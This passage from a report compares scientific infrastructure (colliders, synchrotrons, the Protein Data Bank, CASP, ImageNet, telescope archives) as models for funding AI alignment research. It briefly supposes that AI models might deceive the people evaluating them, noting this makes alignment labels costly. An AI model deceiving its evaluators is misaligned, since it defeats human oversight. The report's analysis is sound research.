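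Governments have yet to agree to pay for the new collider. ScienceAlert reported that critics had called the project "pharaonic", and WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) described difficult negotiations ahead over its cost of about €16 billion. *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) and *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) both treat the scientific case as settled and the funding as uncertain. The cost-benefit study compares the new collider only with having no new collider, so it does little to help governments choose between the collider and other research.

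### Synchrotrons and other user facilities

A synchrotron light source sends electrons around a ring at high speed. Magnets bend the electrons' path, which makes them give off intense X-rays that researchers use to examine samples such as proteins, battery materials and fossils. Examples include Diamond in the UK, ALBA in Spain and the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in France.

These are user facilities, central instruments that outside researchers apply to use. A team typically submits a proposal describing its samples and explaining why it needs the instrument. A panel of scientists ranks the proposals by merit, and facility staff check that the experiments are safe and feasible. Successful teams get a few hours or days on the instrument, with help from resident specialists. Academic users usually pay nothing if they publish their results, while companies can buy time and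 keep theirs private. The National Deep Inference Fabric applies a similar principle to large AI models.

This arrangement leaves good evidence of what the facility is for and who benefits. Managers know which team used the instrument, what it studied, and for how long, so an evaluator can trace an experiment to a published protein structure and then to a drug. Company fees give a minimum value for some of the work, since a company wouldn't pay more than it expected to gain. Rejected proposals could provide a comparison group. If teams that narrowly won time later produced much more than teams that narrowly missed it, the instrument was probably the reason.

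The LHC has thousands of users too, but they work in a few huge collaborations on closely related questions. A synchrotron serves many separate fields, several of which have practical uses, so its value doesn't depend on a single line of research. Medical accelerators are even easier to evaluate, because doctors can compare the survival of patients treated with them to that of patients who had other treatments. According to CERN, two cancer centres that use an accelerator it designed have treated more than 9,000 patients.

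Economists have carried out cost-benefit analyses of ALBA and two other light sources, SOLEIL in France and PETRA III in Germany. Helmers and Overman (2017) did a narrower study of Diamond, *My precious!*, which compared research near the facility in Oxfordshire with research near the runner-up site in north-west England. They found that related work had clustered around Diamond. The comparison with a site that was nearly chosen makes this convincing evidence of a local effect, but weaker evidence of a national gain, because some of the research might otherwise have taken place elsewhere in the country.

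### By-products and the argument from precedent

Physicists built the LHC to make discoveries, but publications and the public's interest in discovery account for only about a fifth of its measured benefits, and 16% of those from its upgrade. In the main estimate for the Future Circular Collider, scientific output accounts for 12%. The rest comes from by-products such as training, software, suppliers' profits and tourism.

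If an alignment facility cost £100 million and earned benefits in the same proportions as the LHC, it would return about £120 million, of which roughly £95 million would be by-products. A government might be content with that, since it cares about jobs and skills as well as science. A funder who wanted to find out whether AI systems are safe would have spent £100 million for about £25 million of relevant benefit.

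Training is the by-product most likely to help alignment, because the field needs skilled researchers. But the collider studies value training by the salaries trainees later earn, whatever the job. If someone learned to inspect AI models at an alignment facility and then took a highly paid job making models more powerful, this method would count that as a large benefit, even though an alignment funder might consider it a loss.

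Alignment infrastructure could still be a good investment, because a single important discovery could outweigh all the by-products. But a funder who relies on that possibility needs evidence that the facility is likely to lead to such a discovery, and a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 that comes mostly from by-products is not that evidence.

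## Curated data and blind prediction: the Protein Data Bank and CASP

The best-known benefit of the Protein Data Bank is that AI systems trained on its contents can now predict the structures of most single proteins. This benefit is closely tied to the archive's subject, unlike most of the measured benefits of colliders.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A protein structure is a record of where the atoms sit in the folded chain. Biologists use structures to work out, for example, how an enzyme works or where a drug might attach.

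Measuring one protein's structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). In X-ray crystallography, the oldest method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, shine X-rays through it (now often at a synchrotron) and work out the atoms' positions from how the rays scatter. Newer methods include cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen samples, and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which mostly suits small proteins in solution.

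Finding a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, is far cheaper than measuring its structure because researchers can read the sequence from DNA. Databases hold hundreds of millions of sequences, but fewer than 0.1% have a measured structure. Biologists have tried since the 1960s to predict the structure from the sequence alone.

### How the archive made structures usable

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. It had 10,000 by 1999, 100,000 by 2014 and more than 230,000 by early 2025, according to *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* (Berman and Burley, 2025), a history by two scientists who have led its US centre. Much of the growth came from better X-ray sources, robots, cryo-electron microscopy and the Protein Structure Initiative, a US programme that made the experiments more efficient.

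Depositing a structure was voluntary at first. By the 1980s structural biologists feared losing valuable data, and Fred Richards and colleagues drew up a petition demanding that scientists deposit their structures before publishing them. In 1989 the International Union of Crystallography published guidelines on depositing data. Most journals eventually required a valid Protein Data Bank identifier before publishing a structure, and many funders imposed a similar condition.

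Scientists had a strong reason to follow the rule because their careers depend on publishing, and editors could enforce it simply by asking for the identifier. Contributors also benefited from each other's data. More than 90% of new crystal structures now rely on molecular replacement, in which researchers use an earlier structure, measured or predicted, as a starting point for interpreting their own X-ray data. A similar journal rule would have less force in alignment research, because AI companies hold much of the relevant data and can publish on their own websites.

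A common file format lets one program read the whole archive. In 1976 the archive adopted a format modelled on the 80-column punch card. The format became very popular, but it limited the number of atoms and chains in a file, and biologists later measured assemblies that exceeded those limits. In the 1990s a working group designed a replacement without them. The archive did not make it the master format until 2014, so even a successful standard needed decades of maintenance.

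The archive also had to guard against errors. A deposited structure is a model fitted to measurements, and researchers can fit it badly. Early checks mostly tested whether the geometry and chemistry were plausible. In 2008 the archive began to require the X-ray data behind each crystal structure, and it made similar rules for NMR in 2010 and cryo-electron microscopy in 2016. Curators can now compare each model with its data, and they produce a validation report for every new structure. Depositors see the report first, then journal editors and reviewers, and finally users. These checks make the archive a more reliable standard for judging predictions, since an undetected error could make a correct prediction look wrong.

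In 2023 the US centre spent about $2.8 million receiving, checking and annotating 6,698 structures, or roughly $420 each. Keeping a structure in the archive cost about $10 a year. Berman and Burley put the total cost of preserving the data at about 1% of the cost of determining the structures. Curation cost so little because laboratories were already producing the data for their own purposes.

Drug companies used the archive long before AlphaFold. According to Berman and Burley, it held structures for about 88% of the protein targets of 171 small-molecule drugs that US regulators approved between 2010 and 2018. Some companies would have determined the structures themselves if they had needed to, so the figure doesn't measure how many drugs depended on the archive.

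### How CASP tests predictions

A program that correctly "predicts" a structure already in the archive may owe its success to the answer being available. Its developers could have adjusted it, knowingly or not, until the output looked right. John Moult, Krzysztof Fidelis and others started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994 to provide a fairer test. CASP relies on blind assessment, which means scoring predictions that teams made before they could know the answers. It takes place every two years. CASP (2026) describes the procedure:

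1. The organisers ask experimental biologists for structures that they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public.
2. The organisers release the sequences of these targets over several months.
3. Teams submit predicted structures by a deadline. Automated servers get only a few days.
4. The organisers score the predictions against the measured structures, and independent assessors interpret the results.
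5. The organisers publish the predictions and scores, and the teams discuss them at a conference.

CASP depends on secrecy, so its call for targets forbids papers, preprints, conference material and public archive entries about a target until the prediction phase ends. Assessors may not compete in the part of the exercise they judge, and competitors may not contact them directly. Where possible, assessors apply the criteria from the previous round, so that a change in scoring isn't mistaken for progress. To earn the assessors' recognition or a conference talk, teams must describe their methods, which helps other groups learn from the winners.

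Biologists supplied 1,300 targets over CASP's first 16 rounds. In return, CASP invites them to co-author papers in a special journal issue. The targets cost CASP very little because other funders pay for the experiments. Each round uses new targets, so a team can't do well just by memorising old answers.

For single proteins, the best-known measure is the global distance test (GDT). It compares the predicted position of one central atom in each amino acid with the measured position, after laying one structure over the other as closely as possible:

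GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the measured one. P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If the four percentages are 50, 70, 90 and 100, the score is 77.5.

Averaging over four distances gives some credit for a prediction that has the right overall shape but poor detail. Researchers informally treat a prediction that scores about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. But the score leaves out most of the atoms, so a high score doesn't guarantee accuracy at the spot where a drug would bind.

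### From 1994 to AlphaFold 2

The scores below are for the best group's typical prediction on the hardest targets, those with no similar structure in the archive to use as a template.

| Rounds | Result |
|---|---|
| 1994 and 1996 | Programs could often model a protein that closely resembled a known one, but mostly failed otherwise |
| 1998 to 2004 | Programs that assembled fragments of known structures began to get some small proteins roughly right |
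| 2006 to 2014 | Scores stayed at around 40, with little overall progress |
| 2016 | Better predictions of which amino acids touch each other brought gains, but scores remained far below experimental accuracy |
| 2018 | The first version of AlphaFold scored nearly 60, and for the first time the best methods got the overall fold of most proteins right |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 scored 87, and 92 across all targets |

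In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) recall that early assessments centred on whether the methods were useful at all. Most assessments now focus on how close biologists are to not needing experiments.

The improvement before AlphaFold came partly from comparing the sequences of the same protein across many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so a program can find pairs that change together and infer that they are close in space. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan et al., 2025) describes AlphaFold 2 as the culmination of work that included this technique and deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

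AlphaFold 2 used several kinds of shared infrastructure. The Protein Data Bank supplied the measured structures it learned from. Public sequence databases supplied related sequences for each protein. They also supplied sequences of proteins with unknown structures, and DeepMind used the system's own confident predictions of those structures as extra training data. CASP supplied a defined task, a score and a test that other scientists trusted. DeepMind added a new network design, the computing power to train it and a large research team. Few university laboratories could have matched these complementary inputs.

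### Would AlphaFold have come without them?

Renaissance Philanthropy attributes AlphaFold's success to a clear task, public data, a numerical score and a leaderboard. CASP and the Protein Data Bank had provided most of this since the 1990s, yet scores on the hardest targets barely moved for a decade. These conditions may have been necessary, but they can't explain why the breakthrough came in 2020 rather than 2005. Larger sequence databases, improved neural networks and cheaper computing explain the timing better.

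DeepMind could probably have built AlphaFold 2, and measured its accuracy, without CASP. Developers could have trained a system on structures released before a certain date and tested it on later ones. CAMEO, an automated service, already tests prediction servers each week on sequences that the Protein Data Bank publishes a few days before the matching structures.

CASP probably led biologists to accept AlphaFold 2 sooner, because they had good reason to doubt a company's account of its own success. Some developers, for example, said that deep learning had solved the prediction of RNA and DNA structures, but in CASP's 2024 round and a later public contest, their methods usually did no better than older approaches. CASP's clear score may also have helped attract DeepMind to protein structure prediction, in which case AlphaFold 2 arrived some unknown number of years earlier than it would have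 without CASP.

The case for the archive is stronger. The experiments behind it cost billions of dollars, and a company would probably not pay that much to train one system. Without the deposition rule, many of the structures would have stayed in individual laboratories in different formats.

But AlphaFold 2 may not have needed such a large archive. OpenFold's developers retrained their open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2 on random samples of the data. With about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the full training set, it was nearly as accurate as with the full set. The archive already had 10,000 structures in 1999.

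The 1999 archive might still not have been enough, because a random sample of the later archive contains more varied proteins than biologists had measured by 1999. The retrained systems could also look up related sequences in modern databases, and they used a design that DeepMind had developed with the full archive. Even so, the result suggests that the later structures added much less to AlphaFold's accuracy than the earlier ones. A funder planning a dataset for alignment should therefore test how performance changes with size before paying for the largest version.

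Access to the data still matters when a system makes a prediction. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI coding agents could predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could use sequence and structure databases, and much worse without them. This is only weak evidence of how much training data a specialised system needs, but it does show that the databases contain useful information these agents could not supply on their own.

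### What changed after AlphaFold 2

In July 2021 DeepMind and EMBL-EBI released a free database of hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, which they later expanded to more than 200 million. Most proteins had no measured structure, and biologists learned much more from the predictions about these than about proteins whose structures had already been measured. Hill and Stein used this difference to estimate AlphaFold's effect.

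Hill and Stein studied about 570,000 well-documented proteins. Only 8% had a measured structure before AlphaFold, and the predictions added little for these, so they served as the comparison group for the other 92%. The study used differences-in-differences, the method Furman and Stern had applied to biological resource centres. Basic research on proteins without an earlier structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to the comparison group. The effect was larger towards the end of the period, and the new papers were much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which strengthens the case that AlphaFold caused the change.

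The estimate doesn't show that total research grew by 15 to 40%, because some scientists may have switched from proteins with measured structures to those without. If each group of proteins had 100 papers a year and ten papers moved from the first group to the second, the second would have 110 and the first 90, a relative increase of 22% with no additional research. A shift towards neglected proteins could still be valuable, and Hill and Stein describe the effect partly as a change in the direction of research.

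Researchers found that the number of structures biologists determined by experiment barely changed after AlphaFold's release. AlphaFold mostly seems to have helped with experiments instead of replacing them. Biologists made much more use of methods that start from an existing structure, especially for proteins that resembled nothing already in the archive. Experimenters may also have continued because they were trained for this work, so steady output doesn't prove that all the experiments are still worthwhile.

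Early drug research showed no shift towards the newly predicted proteins either. Hill and Stein counted published experiments that test whether small molecules bind to a protein, one of the first steps in finding a drug. Their estimates are noisy, cover only three years, and exclude unpublished work at drug companies, including Isomorphic Labs, which Google's parent company set up to apply AlphaFold to drug discovery. Biologists may need to learn more about what these proteins do before anyone can choose them as drug targets.

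An earlier study seems to disagree about experiments. In *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. They matched researchers on their earlier careers, but scientists about to start an ambitious project may be more likely to adopt the tool, so part of the difference may not be due to AlphaFold.

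Even if AlphaFold caused the whole increase, both studies could be right. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. If the teams behind those papers would otherwise have produced about a third fewer structures, as a 47% increase implies, the 2024 total would have been only about 7% lower. A change that small could easily be hidden by ordinary year-to-year variation.

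The findings on applied research differ because the studies asked different questions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers and researchers building on AlphaFold 2 were 23 to 34% more likely than the baseline to be cited in patents, and that papers linked to it were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article. Other leading advances in structural biology brought a similar increase in patent citations, so the patent result may just reflect the attention that fashionable research receives. Neither measure shows that drug developers have moved to proteins whose structures were previously unknown.

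Sun and colleagues provide some independent support for a change in direction. They measured how often biologists determined the structure of a protein unlike any that others had already studied. Before AlphaFold 2, this share fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend.

The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which it made confident predictions, and there was no clear change in trend among papers that didn't cite it. This suggests that AlphaFold helped end the decline, though something else might have ended it. Structures from the AlphaFold papers scored worse on one measure of quality, but the difference disappeared once Sun and colleagues allowed for the poorer experimental data that difficult proteins tend to give.

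Together, the three studies make a good case that AlphaFold changed which proteins biologists study, but they don't yet show a gain in health, 55 years after the archive opened.

### CASP's funding and the 2026 round

CASP's original test became less informative as predictors got better at it. In CASP's *groups analysis* of the 2024 round, the leading entry averaged a GDT of 87.6 across 84 protein domains (parts that fold separately), and the next three came within about half a point. Yuan and colleagues called progress on single proteins since 2022 "very subtle". They also found that most groups were still bad at picking their own best predictions.

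Some protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, remained hard to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, particularly antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise. Each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of these targets.

CASP nearly closed. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, an entry in the US National Institutes of Health's grant database, NIH RePORTER, records an award of $638,990 for the 2024 financial year, roughly the price of determining six protein structures. The award paid for a centre at the University of California, Davis, that recruits targets, collects and checks predictions, runs the numerical analysis and supports the assessors.

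The grant ended on 31 May 2025 with no replacement, and CASP nearly shut down before Google DeepMind gave it enough money for another year. This happened less than a year after AlphaFold's developers had shared a Nobel Prize, so even that success did not secure funding for CASP's upkeep. Part of the trouble may be that CASP depended on an R01, the standard NIH award for a research project, which lasts for a fixed term and has to compete for renewal. That is a poor fit for a service whose value comes from repeating the same test for decades.

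The rescue also made CASP dependent on a company whose systems it had judged. CASP bars assessors from competing and publishes all predictions, which makes favouritism difficult, but a donor could still influence which problems the organisers choose, or stop paying. Alignment funders are likely to face the same problem, because the companies best able to rescue a shared safety test are often those whose models it would evaluate.

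The 17th round went ahead in 2026. According to CASP (2026), 269 groups had registered partway through the prediction season. The organisers now concentrate on problems that deep learning handles poorly:

- complexes involving antibodies and other immune molecules
- small drug-like molecules attached to proteins
- RNA, DNA and their complexes with proteins
- proteins that switch between several shapes
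- membrane proteins, very large proteins, and proteins with few known relatives

As a rule of thumb, CASP's organizers no longer want targets that AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, can already model well. This keeps the test useful but makes suitable targets harder to find. It also makes the average target harder, so scores from different rounds are not directly comparable.

The organisers presented the results in Rome at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), from China's Xinhua news agency, reports that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins and for complexes overall, including immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of their candidate structures, which directly addresses the weakness that the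 2024 assessors identified. But a first place only shows that the team beat its competitors, not how often the winning predictions of immune complexes were accurate enough for biologists to use.

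## Benchmarks with a fixed answer key: ImageNet

ImageNet is a public collection of more than 14 million photographs, each labelled with an object it shows. Its creators ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. A neural network's win in 2012 led most computer vision researchers to switch to neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI systems. The contest could use the same test images for years because the organisers kept the labels secret, whereas CASP needs new protein structures for every round.

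### How the team built the dataset

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. Most of her colleagues were working on better algorithms and testing them on small sets of images. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) reports that some of them doubted that large amounts of training data would be useful. Li took her categories from WordNet, a database begun in 1985 that arranges English words by meaning, from general terms such as "mammal" to specific ones such as "whippet".

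Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe the procedure:

1. The team selected WordNet nouns for things that a photograph can show.
2. It collected candidate images from search engines, using synonyms, longer phrases such as "whippet dog", and translations into other languages.
3. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, read a definition of the category and marked the images that fitted it.

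Workers made mistakes and sometimes disagreed, so several people voted on each image. The team first had at least 10 people vote on each image in a sample from every category, to estimate how reliable a given number of votes was for that category. Workers then voted on each remaining image until the team was confident enough in the answer. A few votes were enough to confirm that an image showed a cat, but confirming a Burmese cat might take five. An independent group checked 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct.

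Li had planned to hire students for the work, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that it would take more than 18 years. Using Mechanical Turk cut this to about two years. Li won none of the federal grants she applied for, and Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how the project strained her laboratory's budget.

The labelling was nevertheless cheap by the standards of scientific infrastructure. Workers screened about 160 million images at roughly 50 a minute. If three people checked each image, the work took about 160,000 hours and would have cost $320,000 at an assumed wage of $2 an hour. That is half of CASP's last annual award from the US government, although it excludes researchers' salaries and computers. The labels were cheap because almost anyone can recognise a cat. Labels for alignment research would probably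 cost more, because few people could tell whether an AI model was deceiving them.

### The contest and its score

The team published ImageNet in 2009 to little interest and launched the contest the next year to attract users. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories. They ran their programs on at least 100,000 unlabelled test images and sent their predicted labels to the organisers for scoring.

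Each image had only one official label but might show several objects. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of an apple and a strawberry would be wrong if the label was "strawberry". The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image:

top-5 error = images for which none of the five guesses matches the label ÷ all test images

The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts.

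| Year | Winning top-5 error | Winning method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Image features designed by hand, plus a simpler learning method |
| 2011 | 25.8% | A similar approach |
| 2012 | 16.4% | AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Several neural networks averaged together |
| 2014 | 6.7% | GoogLeNet, a deeper network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | ResNet, a network with more than 100 layers |
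| 2016 | 3.0% | Several networks combined |
| 2017 | 2.3% | SENet, another deep network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet. A version also trained on other ImageNet images had an error rate of 15.3%, the figure given in many accounts.

### What the 2012 result depended on

The 2012 results show that ImageNet's data were not enough to cause the advance in AI that followed, though people often credit ImageNet with it. The five losing teams had the same training images as the winner, and the best of them had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds that year, which may have made the task harder, but the older methods were clearly not improving much.

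The method was not enough on its own either. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which scans an image for small patterns and combines them into larger ones. Yann LeCun had developed such networks two decades earlier, and banks used them to read cheques. Understanding AI notes that AlexNet's design was much like LeCun's, but AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) explains that earlier networks had needed far more labelled data and computing power than they had.

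Even 1.2 million images were barely enough for AlexNet. Without the extra training examples the team made by cropping and mirroring the originals, the network overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training images that didn't help with new ones. PASCAL VOC, an earlier contest, had about 20,000 images in 2010, and AlexNet would probably have failed with so few.

Two Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games, trained the network in five to six days. In 2006, Nvidia had released CUDA, software that let programmers use its GPUs for other calculations. The company spent billions of dollars on this effort, intending it for scientific computing rather than neural networks.

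The contest also needed a team that could combine these inputs. Hinton's group had already used CUDA to train a speech recognition network in 2009. Only six teams took part in 2012, and no other entrant used a deep neural network. If Hinton's group had not entered, the third contest might have looked as disappointing as the second.

ImageNet was therefore probably necessary for the 2012 result, but so were the chips, the method and the team. An analyst who credits each of these four inputs with the whole gain counts it four times. Calculating ImageNet's return by dividing the value of the AI boom by the cost of labelling the images would wrongly credit ImageNet with the whole gain.

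ImageNet may have brought the advance forward by a few years. Hinton's speech results suggest that neural networks would have spread without it, and other researchers could have used search engines and Mechanical Turk to build a similar collection. Nobody can say how long that would have taken, especially since so few researchers thought it worth doing.

Accounts of the project emphasise different parts of it. Olga Russakovsky, who helped run the contest, told Schwarz that the results would have been impossible without the data. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives more credit to the shared competition than to the dataset alone. *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* (Li and Krishna, 2022) credits the choice of important problems that many researchers could pursue together. ImageNet combined all three, so its history can't show how much each contributed.

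A second contest task, in which programs had to find and name every relevant object in an image, gives a little more evidence. When a University of Amsterdam team retrained its 2013 program on the larger 2014 dataset, its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3 out of 100. The team's improved 2014 program scored 32.0 on the same data. Better methods thus raised the score more than extra data did, though this comparison doesn't show how well the team could have done without a large dataset.

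ImageNet proved its value three years after publication and about five years after work began. That is fast for scientific infrastructure, but the other inputs were nearly ready. WordNet alone had taken more than 20 years to build. A funder who reviewed the project in 2011 would have seen two years of modest gains and a drop from 11 competing teams to 4. Li had begun to wonder whether the project had failed.

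### Shared tasks and the speed of research

US government agencies had used this kind of contest long before ImageNet. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, began to organise its speech recognition programmes around shared tasks. Teams worked with the same recordings, and a government standards laboratory scored their systems on recordings the teams had not seen. The agency could then see which methods worked without judging the theories behind them. It later ran similar programmes for written language. PASCAL VOC brought yearly contests to image recognition in 2005.

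Donoho, the statistician whom Renaissance Philanthropy quotes on the common task method, explains in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) that when researchers share their data and code and compete on a common score, anyone can rerun the best method and start improving it almost immediately. He calls this "frictionless reproducibility". Without it, a researcher may spend months trying to reproduce a result from a written description and still not know whether a different score comes from a better method or different test data.

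Events after 2012 fit this argument well. Krizhevsky and colleagues released their GPU code, and most entrants in 2013 used similar networks. The number of teams grew to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014, while the winning error fell by more than half in two years.

The score also helped settle a scientific dispute over neural networks. Around the time of AlexNet's victory, a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues because reviewers thought that its use of neural networks meant it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet's lead of almost 10 percentage points on a widely accepted test was hard to dismiss on those grounds.

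Donoho's argument is less useful for explaining where the winning idea came from. Like CASP in the decade to 2014, the 2010 and 2011 contests had data and a clear score but produced little progress. A shared task seems better at spreading a good method than at producing one.

### Overfitting, label errors and saturation

When researchers use the same test images for years, trying many versions of a program and keeping the ones that score best, their choices may come to suit those particular images. To check for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure closely, using photographs from the same period and similar instructions for workers.

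Every model did worse on the new images. The best model's first guess was right 72% of the time, down from 83%. With five guesses, accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which Recht and colleagues equate to about five years of progress.

Overfitting was probably not the main cause. Later models came out of more years of tuning, so overfitting should have made them lose more. They generally lost slightly less:

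new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Each percentage point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. AlexNet trailed the best model by 26 points on the old images and 28 on the new ones, so the progress after 2012 was real. The ranking of the models also barely changed.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, scores returned almost exactly to their original level. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) offers a possible explanation for the added difficulty. Recht's team had tried to match difficulty using the share of workers who agreed that an image fitted its category, but a limited number of votes measures that share imprecisely. If most candidates are poor, many of those with good votes are poor images that received them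 by chance. The new set could then match the old one on measured agreement and still contain harder images.

A researcher can choose between two methods using only the ranking, but anyone deciding whether a system is safe to use also needs to know how often it will fail. That failure rate changed a great deal with small differences in how people selected the images.

Label errors also limit what the benchmark can measure. Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 mistakes in 1,500 test images, but later studies estimated that more than 6% of labels were wrong in the validation set, a separate group of images that researchers use during development. Part of the gap may come from stricter definitions of an error. The winning top-5 error of 2.25% was lower than the estimated share of wrong labels, which is possible because programs had five guesses and could learn the labellers' habits. At that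 level, a lower error doesn't necessarily mean better recognition.

By 2017 the contest was saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to measure much further progress. Of the 38 teams that year, 29 had an error below 5%. The organisers ended the contest and planned a harder one with three-dimensional images, but it never took place.

Researchers can also keep using a popular benchmark for too long. The organisers tried to retire part of the contest in 2014, but companies including Google and Facebook objected because they liked having a central benchmark. ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, were still among the most widely used tests when Recht and colleagues examined them in 2019. Relying on the same two datasets makes results easy to compare, but it can draw effort away from problems that neither covers.

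### What the score rewarded

From 2012, 120 of the 1,000 categories were dog breeds. Each category had the same number of test images, so dogs made up 12% of the score. A team could raise its ranking by getting better at telling terriers apart, whether or not that ability was useful to anyone.

The well-known claim that programs surpassed humans in 2015 relies on a human error rate of 5.1%, which came from one person who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0%. Russakovsky and colleagues found that 37% of the first person's mistakes involved similar animals, such as breeds of dog or species of bird. Another 24% happened because the person didn't know that the right category was on the list.

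GoogLeNet had different weaknesses. About a fifth of its mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as sunglasses on a standing person, and 13% involved photographs with colour or contrast filters. The human made almost no mistakes of either kind. A lower error rate than a human's therefore meant better performance on this mixture of images, not better vision in general.

The benefits did extend beyond the contest's 1,000 categories. Researchers found that a network trained on ImageNet was a good starting point for other vision tasks, and companies soon put such networks to commercial use. But these were gains in what AI systems could do, which the contest rewarded. A safety benchmark on which more capable models automatically score higher would also risk advancing capabilities.

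## Reuse of open data: telescope archives and sky surveys

Telescope archives hold images and measurements of the sky that astronomers can download and use to study their own questions, including ones the original observers never considered. This differs from ImageNet, where every team worked on the same task and was scored by the same measure.

Reuse means the analysis of data by researchers who did not belong to the team that obtained them. Studies of archives usually sort papers into three groups:

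- A team paper has at least one author from the team that planned the observations.
- An archival paper has no author from that team.
- A part-archival paper combines several sets of observations, and its authors helped to plan some of them but not others.

### How a telescope archive works

Astronomers compete for time on the Hubble Space Telescope much as other scientists do for time on a synchrotron. When a team's observations reach the archive, software removes distortions caused by the instrument and converts the signals to standard units. The archive also records how it processed the data. Later users therefore don't need to know the camera as well as its builders do.

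The observing team usually has the data to itself for a year or less, so that competitors can't publish first, and then anyone can download them. When Hubble's managers cut the longest exclusive period from 12 months to 6, teams did not clearly publish sooner. Half of all observing programmes take more than about 1.5 years to produce a first paper. Surveys, which scan large areas of sky to a fixed plan, typically release their data to everyone in stages.

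### How much astronomers reuse

*The Impact of the MAST Data Archive* (Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues, 2025) examined a US archive that holds data from more than twenty missions, most of them NASA space telescopes. Software searched nearly 40 journals for the missions' names. Staff then checked whether each paper had analysed the data, since "Kepler" can mean a telescope, a crater on the Moon or the astronomer. They found more than 37,000 refereed articles from the past 50 years. A second check of 219 papers suggested that about 95% of the staff's judgements about data use were correct.

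Within eight years of Hubble's launch in 1990, archival and part-archival papers outnumbered team papers. Shaw and colleagues put the current ratio at more than 3 to 1 in their summary, but their detailed discussion supports only a ratio above 2 to 1. The James Webb Space Telescope began scientific work in 2022, and outsiders have already written roughly a third of its papers.

Reuse can start sooner when there is no exclusive period. *The Cosmic Evolution Early Release Science Survey (CEERS)* (2025) describes a Webb programme whose data became public immediately. In about two years, outside astronomers led 103 papers and the team led 71. But these were also some of the first Webb data available, so openness was not the only reason to use them.

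De Marchi's *The impact of archival research with ESA Space Science missions* (2025) finds similar results for the European Space Agency (ESA). Across the 25 missions it covers, more than half of the papers are archival. The share exceeds 90% for Planck, which mapped the afterglow of the Big Bang. It is 100% by definition for Gaia, which maps the stars, because no team gets Gaia's data early. For the two missions with a detailed comparison, archival papers received about as many citations as the rest, so outsiders were not just writing minor follow-ups.

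The American and European percentages aren't directly comparable. De Marchi calls a paper archival if the principal investigator is not an author, even if other team members are. Shaw and colleagues call a paper archival only if no team member is an author. This probably understates reuse, because a paper written decades later doesn't count as archival if even one author was part of a large original team.

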